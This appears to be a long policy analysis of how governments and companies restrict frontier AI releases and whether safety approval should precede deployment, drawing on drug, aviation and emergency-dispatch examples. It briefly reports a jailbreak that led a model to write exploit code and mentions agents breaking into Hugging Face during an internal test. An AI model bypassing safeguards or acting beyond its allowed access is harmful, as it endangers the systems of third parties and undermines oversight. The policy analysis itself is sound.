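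The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called it a narrow technique that revealed only minor flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tried eight other models on the exploit, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

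If Anthropic's tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep this ability from attackers. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can check it fairly easily. The government's better argument is that one successful bypass may lead to others, and the model behind Fable's safeguards was much better at hacking than its competitors.

On June 26 Lutnick let selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also stopped more harmless coding requests. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are attacks, and a filter blocks 99% of the attacks and 2% of everything else:

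Attacks blocked = 100 × 0.99 = 99

Harmless requests blocked = 999,900 × 0.02 ≈ 20,000

The filter would block about 200 harmless requests for each attack. Anthropic sends blocked requests to a weaker model, which reduces the disruption for most users. The filter disrupts security staff more because their legitimate work looks most like an attack.

### OpenAI's limited launch

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied on June 26. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default, saying it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders, but said it had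 agreed because cooperation was the best path to a wider release within weeks.

The administration cleared the broad launch in early July, and OpenAI scheduled it for July 9, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). The restriction therefore lasted about two weeks.

OpenAI's cooperation was legally voluntary, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the June events together amount to a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion. Lutnick's own description supports them. He said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment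 of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### What the government tests

The order tells agencies to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models are covered. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also tests models. According to the James Madison Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI access to models before their release since 2024.

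Officials and outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. The US government still ordered Anthropic to withdraw the model three days after its release. Testing before release can make a serious jailbreak less likely, but to respond to later discoveries, a government also needs some power over models already in use.

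The benchmark covers only hacking. Researchers at IAPS, a think tank on AI policy, want the government to also consider whether a model could help make biological or chemical weapons or speed up AI research. They want checks on models that companies use internally and never sell, too. A check tied to public release could miss those models, even though internal use can also be dangerous, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

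### What the public can see

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

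In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) reports that about 100 organizations had early access in August under unpublished criteria. The administration had also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Even developers may learn little about their own models, because under the order, agencies will share results only "as appropriate".

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test could help attackers and let developers train models to pass it. But the government could keep the test questions secret while publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review. De Mooy points out that export rules have long done this for encryption, with public limits on key length and secret methods of assessment.

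A public threshold would be hard to set. Several laws and bills use the amount of computation used to train a model, which a company knows in advance. De Mooy cites 10²⁶ operations, the figure in an earlier federal rule. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year used less, including some that advanced the frontier. A threshold at that level would have missed them, so the government would also need to test what models can do.

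### Challenging a refusal in court

The executive order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) adds that developers who take part will have little ability to dispute a "covered" label, because the record is classified and the order defines no standard for the label.

A company can decline to take part, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" to limit models that do not follow the process set out in the order (S&P Global, 2026). He also said the letter to Anthropic had not needed the review by other departments that an ordinary license application gets.

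The letter's legal basis is open to challenge. Export law covers the transfer of goods and technology, but someone who uses Claude over the internet receives only answers and never the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Mayer Brown notes that three official opinions between 2009 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January the House passed a bill to extend those controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

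The Commerce Department could argue that access to a model gives away some of its technology, because a foreign company can train a copy on the model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive. Under the same rules, showing a program's machine-readable code to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though an expert can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

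A company with a good argument may still lose, because Congress exempted these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), a case about files for 3D-printed guns, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this exemption made the Commerce Department's export decisions effectively unreviewable. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington, D.C., where that ruling isn't binding, over the Fable order. It argues in part that the department exceeded its legal authority. Without the Administrative Procedure Act, such claims seldom succeed, and the Supreme Court compared one to a "Hail Mary pass" in 2025.

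A constitutional claim may work better. Anthropic persuaded Judge Lin that the Pentagon had punished it for its speech, but she had officials' hostile public statements as evidence. In an export case, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 756.3 Judicial review of agency action* also lets the government show the judge classified evidence that the company never sees. A company whose main product is offline loses customers every day, so it has good reason to negotiate before any court rules.

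### The September accord

On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. The name gives little indication of which models the accord covers, because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know the standards.

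Auditors could notice problems that a test of a finished model would miss, such as poor security around its weights or a safety team that managers ignore. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can favor a lenient one, a familiar problem in financial accounting. The accord is also voluntary, so an auditor who finds a serious fault has no power under it to stop a release.

### Three proposals in Congress

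By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would give the government clear legal power over frontier models. None has become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals would not override stronger state laws.

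Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to how the FDA treats medical devices, because a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator had too few staff, safe models would wait along with dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also lets the government block a dangerous model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. The lack of standards gives the regulator flexibility, but companies would find it harder to predict what might get a model blocked.

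The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, could let the government intervene earliest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see a problem before a model was ready for release. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and it contains liability rules for developers.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by November, or about once every two and a half months. At that pace, it would release seven more versions before most of the law took effect. Some delay is hard to avoid, since a new regulator has to hire people who can test these models, and AI companies pay them very well. Congress could shorten the delay by letting CAISI start the work with its existing staff.

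### Europe's rules for high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates particular uses of AI. Its high-risk list includes tools for judges and software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

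Most providers of systems on this list assess themselves. An outside body takes part in assessing some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. A company that sells hiring software can therefore put it on the market before a regulator has seen it, but the company must keep the evidence from its assessment, and authorities can later order the product withdrawn.

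These rules were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026. The technical standards that companies needed in order to prepare were late, and the EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone the rules.

| High-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

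Rejected job applicants will have to wait 16 months longer for these protections, though they already have some rights under data protection law. The delay is easier to justify for small companies, which would have struggled to guess what the missing standards would require.

Frontier models come under a separate part of the Act, which has applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must notify the European Commission, test for serious risks and report serious incidents, but they do not need approval to release a model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties and, if necessary, require a company to withdraw a model. Unlike the letter to Anthropic, this power comes from a published law, and a company can challenge its use in the EU's courts.

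### What companies do unasked

Anthropic had restricted a model two months before the government did. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organizations to secure their software in a program called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The lead in exploiting flaws gave Anthropic a real reason for caution, though skeptics could still suspect marketing, since calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it.

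In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei announced three more restrictions at Anthropic. The company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay was meant to give it time to improve security and alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. It also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which includes work on building more powerful models. The wait gives staff time to notice bad behavior first.

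The training delay will probably do little to slow AI progress. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. At the midpoint, this is about 6% of the delay:

2.5 days ÷ 42 days ≈ 0.06

A small effect is plausible, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors have not stopped. But if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a security weakness, the fix could be worth much more than the two or three days.

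Companies can quickly adopt or drop voluntary restrictions. Anthropic can resume training or release whenever it chooses, and competition gives it a reason to do so.

### Arbitrary, secret and unequal

Critics of the June order say it was arbitrary. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes it for following no formal testing process or agreed threshold and for coming after customers had begun to rely on the model. The government did not withdraw the other models that Anthropic says could write the same exploit. It was also fighting Anthropic in court over the supply-chain designation, and Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. This does not prove that the order was retaliation, since Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and had little reason to invent a problem. But without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the government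 would have sent another company the same letter.

Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. A president could approve one company's model in a week and hold back a competitor's for a month, and nobody outside the government would know whether the evidence justified the difference. The Center for American Progress makes this argument, though it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions but require disclosure and court review.

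The complaint that the system favors large firms applies more to customers than to developers. Both companies the government restricted in June are among the biggest AI developers. Among customers, the trusted partners included operators of critical infrastructure. A security company with ten employees has little chance of negotiating its way onto an unpublished list, even though it may protect hospitals and banks that need the same tools. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argues that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders and helped Chinese competitors.

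Defenders of the order say the government had no slower tool ready. The June framework was ten days old and had no agreed procedures, Congress had passed no law for such cases, and ordinary rulemaking takes months. A letter to one company could take effect the same evening. If officials sincerely believed the jailbreak gave attackers a dangerous weapon, they would have found it hard to justify waiting for a better process. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, agrees that the government turned to blunt remedies because it lacked a standard process and proportionate remedies.

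This is a fair defense of acting quickly on June 12, but the order the government chose is harder to defend. It could have sought a narrower restriction, such as suspending Fable 5's help with security tasks while Anthropic built the new filter, and let people keep using the model for everything else. The lack of time also cannot explain why the framework was still secret in November. De Mooy proposes a fixed time limit on each review, after which the company may release the model unless the government cites a legal power to stop the release and gives its reasons. Officials could still act the same day in an emergency, but they would have to explain their decision afterwards.

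## Should safety procedures come before deployment?

A government can require an AI system's maker to show that the system is safe before anyone uses it, or it can let the maker go ahead and pay for any harm. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the Harvard economist Steven Shavell (1983) identified four conditions that determine which approach works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether that party can escape being sued, and what each approach costs to run.

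### Shavell's four conditions

An AI developer usually knows its own model better than an official does, which is a reason to rely on liability rather than on procedures required before deployment. If the developer expects to pay for accidents, it has a reason to use that knowledge to choose precautions that suit the model. Sometimes the government knows more, as when a spy agency knows about hacking methods the developer has never heard of.

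Liability is also often cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts need to act only after someone gets hurt, while a regulator has to check every product. Shavell (2005) notes in *Liability for Accidents* that this advantage can be large when accidents are unlikely.

The other two conditions favor safety checks before deployment. A company has too little reason to prevent a disaster if it could not pay for the damage, and even less if nobody would sue it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company made it.

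Liability alone suits an agent that issues small refunds, because its mistakes are easy to trace and cheap to repair. It is much less suitable for a model that could help someone attack a power grid. For many of the cases in between, Shavell concludes that liability and regulation should be used together. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) describes a regulator that cannot tell which companies pose the most risk and therefore sets one standard for all of them.

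Suppose one company should ideally spend $4 million on testing and another, riskier company should spend $30 million. A single standard of $15 million would make the first spend too much and the second too little. If both can also be sued for harm, the regulator can lower the standard to perhaps $6 million, because the risk of lawsuits gives the second company a reason to spend more. This works only if that risk is serious enough to push the second company above the minimum.

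### When the damage exceeds the company's value

Suppose an AI system has a 0.1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm, and a $200 million precaution would halve that chance:

Expected harm = 0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million

Value of the precaution to society = ½ × $500 million = $250 million

The precaution is worth buying, since it costs $50 million less than the harm it prevents. But a company worth $50 billion cannot lose more than $50 billion, however much damage it does:

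Company's expected loss = 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million

Value of the precaution to the company = ½ × $50 million = $25 million

A company that cares only about money will not spend $200 million to save $25 million. If victims could successfully sue only half the time, the company would save just $12.5 million.

By the same calculation, the precaution is financially worthwhile for a company worth at least $400 billion. Alphabet and Microsoft are worth far more than that, so the argument is weaker for the largest developers than for start-ups. However, a court cannot collect a company's stock market value, much of which would vanish after a catastrophe. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider such liability unfair or socially undesirable.

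Some proposals try to fix liability instead of replacing it. The government could tax the company on its expected harm, which in this example would be $500 million without the precaution and $250 million with it. The company could afford either tax, and the $250 million saving would give it a reason to buy the precaution. But officials would have to estimate the 0.1% probability, and nobody has good data on such rare events.

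A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them cannot pay for. This would give them a reason to check on one another, like members of a mutual insurer. The idea is promising for disasters that the industry as a whole could pay for.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that liability should take priority over regulation, because the basic problem is that developers do not bear the risks they impose on others. Van der Merwe and colleagues want both but would choose regulation if they could have only one. Weil's approach is persuasive where a court can measure the harm and collect damages. It fails for the worst cases, since an article in Noema points out that nobody would be left to sue over human extinction.

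### Deployments that are hard to reverse

Checking a system's safety before deployment is worth more when it would be hard to stop using the system later. Suppose a county lets software decide which emergency calls need an ambulance immediately, and there is a 10% chance that the software has a serious fault, which would do $5 million of harm a month. If the county has kept its human dispatchers, it can switch back within a month of finding the fault. If it has dismissed them, hiring and training replacements takes 18 months.

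Expected harm with dispatchers = 0.1 × 1 × $5 million = $0.5 million

Expected harm without dispatchers = 0.1 × 18 × $5 million = $9 million

A $3 million trial that would reveal the fault is well worth the money in the second situation, but wasteful in the first. The county could also keep some dispatchers for the first two years, which would make the decision easier to reverse and might cost less than a longer trial.

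A company cannot reverse the release of a model's weights, because anyone can copy them and no later order will retrieve every copy. The last good opportunity to stop such a model is therefore before its release. A model that runs only on the company's servers is easier to withdraw, though its customers may struggle without it. The Pentagon, for example, gave itself 180 days to remove Claude.

### How drug approval began

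Under a 1906 act, American companies could sell a new medicine without first getting the government's approval or giving it any information about the drug. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid antibacterial drug dissolved in a poison related to antifreeze, and 107 people died, many of them children. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the company had broken the law only by calling the product an "elixir", a word reserved for drugs containing alcohol.

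In 1938 Congress required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. The requirement was weak by today's standards, because an application succeeded automatically if the FDA did not act in time. Even so, it helped Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, keep the sedative thalidomide off the US market. The drug caused malformations in thousands of babies in Western Europe.

The scandal prompted a stricter law in 1962. Companies then also had to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug worked, wait for the FDA's explicit approval, and report harmful effects (Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*).

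The 1938 law is good evidence for prior approval, since a simple animal safety test would probably have revealed the poison. The evidence for the 1962 law is more mixed. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted by Econlib, argue that it would have done little or nothing to prevent the thalidomide births. They have a point, because the 1938 rules had already kept the drug off the American market. But those rules barely controlled drug trials, and the manufacturer had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on patients. The 1962 law tightened control over trials and required patients' informed consent.

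### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts. In both crashes, software pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

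Boeing had assumed that 737 MAX pilots would recognize and correct the problem within about four seconds, but one of its test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's employees. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

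After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the software could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had the power to ground the planes, but it let them fly while Boeing worked on a repair and grounded them only after the second crash.

An approval procedure can therefore go through every stage without protecting anyone. Still, certification probably deserves part of the credit for US airlines going almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. The 737 MAX is better evidence that reviewers need independence from the company, and from managers who want to please it, than that certification is useless.

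### Eight steps for one AI system

A full safety procedure has eight steps, which the county could apply to its emergency-call software.

The first step is to state how the software will be used. The county might say that the software will sort calls in English and Spanish from people in that county, and that a dispatcher will take over if the caller asks. This matters because evidence about adults calling from home is little help in predicting how the software will handle calls from children or from a crowded highway.

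Next, the county lists the hazards. The software could mistake a cardiac arrest for fainting, misunderstand a strong accent or fail during a storm when hundreds of people call at once. Dispatchers who rarely take calls could also lose their skills.

The tests should cover each hazard. They might reveal that software that does well on recordings makes little difference in practice, as happened in a Danish project. In 2019 Blomberg and colleagues ran software on 108,607 recorded emergency calls in Copenhagen. It recognized 84% of cardiac arrests, compared with about 73% for the dispatchers who had taken the calls. They then ran a randomized trial in which some dispatchers received the software's alerts. Of the cardiac arrests it flagged, dispatchers recognized 93% with the alert and 91% without it, a difference that chance could explain.

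In the fourth step, the vendor writes a safety case for the stated use. The case's main claim might be that the software misses no more emergencies than the county's dispatchers do. Each supporting claim needs evidence, and Danish recordings would be poor evidence about callers in Texas. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces safety cases to the nuclear industry in 1965 and explains that a company should maintain one from the start of development until it retires the system.

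A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for it. An official inquiry found that the document was full of errors and missed the main dangers, partly because everyone assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record must be safe. Nancy Leveson, who studies software safety at MIT, warned in 2011 that people asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

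In the fifth step, independent review, outsiders should therefore try to show that the software is unsafe. They need recordings the vendor has never seen, and their pay should not depend on the result.

The sixth step is staged deployment. The software might first listen to calls without acting on them, then sort calls on quiet nights with a dispatcher ready to overrule it, and only later handle all of the county's calls. The seventh is incident reporting. Hospitals could report every patient who died or needed intensive care within a day of the software rating their call as not urgent. Otherwise, the county might never connect these cases to the software.

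Finally, the county should give a named official the power to withdraw the software, set in advance the error rate at which she must do so, and keep enough dispatchers to handle calls without it. The FAA's delay in grounding the 737 MAX after the first crash shows why that error rate should be in writing.

### Safety cases and approval for frontier models

The procedure is harder to apply to a frontier model, because people use it for thousands of purposes and its developer cannot state just one. Researchers have tried to solve this by focusing on particular dangers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists a template from the UK's AI Security Institute for an "inability argument". The developer argues that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as carry out a major cyberattack, even without safeguards. This argument gets harder to make as models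 improve. If a model can carry out the attack, its developer has to show instead that safeguards will stop people from using that ability, which requires much more evidence.

Several US proposals from 2026 would make parts of the procedure compulsory. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards and mandatory independent evaluations. They want evaluators to examine models before internal use as well as before public release. This would cover cases like the attack on Hugging Face, which involved agents that OpenAI had not yet released.

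That month, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). This combination resembles Shavell's advice to use both systems. But the draft would also override state AI laws, while the coalition wants states to remain free to set stricter rules than the federal ones.

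A bipartisan House bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order could work for a model on the company's own servers, but it would do little about copies that people had already downloaded.

### The cost of delay

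The most serious objection to prior approval is that people die while they wait for useful products. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) estimated that the 1962 drug law hurt patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines. Patients lost far more from good drugs that companies never developed than they saved by not buying drugs that didn't work. New chemical compounds reaching the US market fell from an average of 42 a year in 1951–1962 to 16 a year in 1963–1970.

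The law probably did not cause the whole decline, because drug discovery also slowed in Britain, where the rules were looser. But a 1985 article from the libertarian Cato Institute reported that the cost of developing a new drug had risen to about $24 million by 1976, at least ten times as much as in the early 1960s.

Later research mostly supports faster review. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for 60% more review staff. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 to drugs that the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons. *Peltzman Revisited*, by the economist Casey Mulligan, finds that accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The FDA still reviewed the products in these cases, so the results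 are much better evidence for hiring more reviewers than for abolishing review.

How long a review should last depends on the danger. Suppose the emergency-call software would save 100 lives a year nationwide, but there is a 5% chance of a hidden fault that would kill 2,000 people before anyone noticed. A trial that detects such a fault 80% of the time saves, on average:

0.05 × 0.8 × 2,000 = 80 lives

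A six-month trial is worthwhile even though about 50 people die because of the delay, but a year-long trial is not, because the number rises to about 100. RAND uses the same reasoning to argue against waiting for near-perfect driverless cars. The objection therefore leaves a case for prior approval only where a mistake could be very large or hard to reverse, which excludes a tool that drafts charts. Even where approval is justified, the objection limits how long the review should take.

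Regulators may also be slower than they should be by this calculation, because an official who approves a deadly product can expect a public inquiry, while patients who die waiting for a good product rarely know that it could have saved them. A fixed deadline for each review would help if the regulator has enough staff to meet it.

### What tests miss and what competitors do

Tests can't reveal everything that will happen in real use, which is another objection to requiring them before deployment. The Copenhagen trial illustrates this limit, and the FDA relies on reports from doctors and companies because of it. The limit is a reason to deploy in stages and report incidents, but not to skip the tests. A county would still want to know that its software fails on Spanish-speaking callers before using it for emergency calls.

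Companies also say that if they wait, their competitors will not. Within one country, this is a good reason to make a procedure compulsory, since being careful then doesn't put a company at a disadvantage. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that without such rules, one developer's poor practices could weaken the others' incentives to be careful.

Foreign competitors are a bigger problem for some uses than for others. A foreign company that wants to sell emergency-call software to an American county would have to follow American rules. But criminals can use a model that a foreign company has published, and a rival army will not wait for the Pentagon's review. For frontier models and weapons, foreign competition limits what one country can achieve alone. A national rule could still prevent accidents at home, but it would slow the country down somewhat, and an international agreement would be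 much more useful.

### Established companies and inexpert regulators

An approval process can protect large companies from competition. A $10 million process would cost a company with annual sales of $1 billion 1% of those sales, but it would cost a company with annual sales of $20 million half. Large companies can also afford to lobby the agency that writes the rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts are less vulnerable to this kind of influence, because many different judges decide the cases.

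Drug law offers a partial solution. Since 1984, a company making a generic drug has only had to show that it is equivalent to the approved original, without repeating the original trials. *Peltzman Revisited* reports that more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell after Congress made generics easier to approve in 2017. AI regulators could similarly charge a small company a lower fee and let it rely on tests of the model it builds on, while still requiring it to test its own use of the model. The danger of protecting large companies is therefore a reason to design the procedure carefully rather than abandon it.

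The objection that regulators lack expertise is harder to answer. If an agency cannot distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, requiring its approval delays both and gives the public false confidence. Company fees can pay for more experts, as they did at the FDA, but an agency that depends on those fees may become reluctant to refuse the companies approval. Expertise alone is also not enough, since managers at the FAA overruled the agency's own experts.

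*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, accepts that governments need to prepare before an approval system can work. It lists three urgent priorities for the next few years and four more measures to pursue seriously before approval rules take effect. This order is sensible because a regulator that starts without reliable tests will have to trust the developers it is supposed to check.

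Nobody knows how to certify a general-purpose model as safe for every use, so it makes no sense to require that yet. The lack of expertise doesn't rule out narrower checks, such as testing whether a model can break into a bank's computers. It is an even weaker objection to requiring approval for a single use, like the emergency-call software, because the county has years of recorded calls and can find out what happened to the patients.

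## What the cases share and where they differ

Each row of the table gives the main refusal in one of the nine cases.

| Case | Who can refuse | Ground | Before or after harm | What would lift the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars on California freeways | California DMV | Danger to road workers | Before | Proof that the cars handle work zones |
| AI prescription renewals in Utah | State officials and the FDA | Patient safety | Before | A good record at each stage |
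| Damage by AI agents | Courts | Carelessness or a defect | After | Better precautions |
| AI exclusions in insurance | Insurers | Losses they cannot price | Before | Claims data and tests of agents |
| Welfare and court decisions | Courts and legislatures | No legal authority, or nobody who answers for the decision | Mostly after | A law that authorizes the decision and allows appeals |
| Automated ports | Dockworkers' union | Lost jobs | Before | Pay guarantees in a new contract |
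| Claude in the US military | Anthropic | Unreliable weapons, mass surveillance | Before | A more reliable model for weapons, new privacy law for surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | Senior Pentagon officials | Law of war, reliability | Before | Tests and legal review, or an urgent waiver |
| Frontier model release | Commerce Department and developers | Hacking ability | Before | Stronger safeguards |

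In seven of the nine rows, someone can refuse the system before it harms anyone. The exceptions are AI agents and decisions by the state, where whoever wanted the system could start using it without outside permission. Better test results would help lift most of the refusals, but not the dockworkers' ban.

### Whether AI spreads slowly where errors are costly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that AI spreads slowly in tasks where errors have serious consequences, and they expect this to continue even if models improve quickly. After a laboratory invents a better method, companies still have to build products with it, and people and organizations have to change how they work. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up clearly in productivity figures, because factory owners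 first had to redesign their buildings around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems used simple, decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because complex models can fail in ways that tests miss. A tool from the hospital software company Epic seemed accurate at predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but it missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the sepsis.

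Driverless cars are the other main example. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, which it could do because a lost game hurts nobody. Driverless cars also improve through practice, but they took more than two decades to develop because each move onto harder roads could injure people.

The list of 50 uses suggests that organizations avoid complex models, not that they avoid automated decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor note that these uses have proliferated. Robodebt used little more than arithmetic, yet it raised false debts against hundreds of thousands of Australians. Its errors did great harm, but for years most of that harm fell on the people who received the debts.

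Suppose a system saves its operator $1 million a year and does $3 million of harm to other people. If the operator has to pay for a share *s* of that harm, it profits from using the system as long as:

*s* × $3 million < $1 million, or *s* < ⅓

An operator that pays for all the harm the system causes will not use it, but one that pays for only a tenth of the harm gains $700,000 a year from using it. Costly errors therefore slow deployment only if the operator pays for enough of the harm, or if someone else can refuse the system on behalf of the people at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, writing that companies have often competed by neglecting safety, as in mining and meatpacking, and that such competition ends when regulation makes companies bear the cost.

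### Critics who expect faster adoption

The most detailed reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These people could easily consult a chatbot without their hospital or law firm buying a special system.

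However, a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still decides on the treatment. Many of the rules in the nine cases apply when a machine acts without a person, as with driverless cars, automated cranes and prescription renewals. Both sides can be right about medicine, since doctors took up chatbots within a couple of years, but doctors in Utah were still approving every prescription renewal by AI seven months into the pilot.

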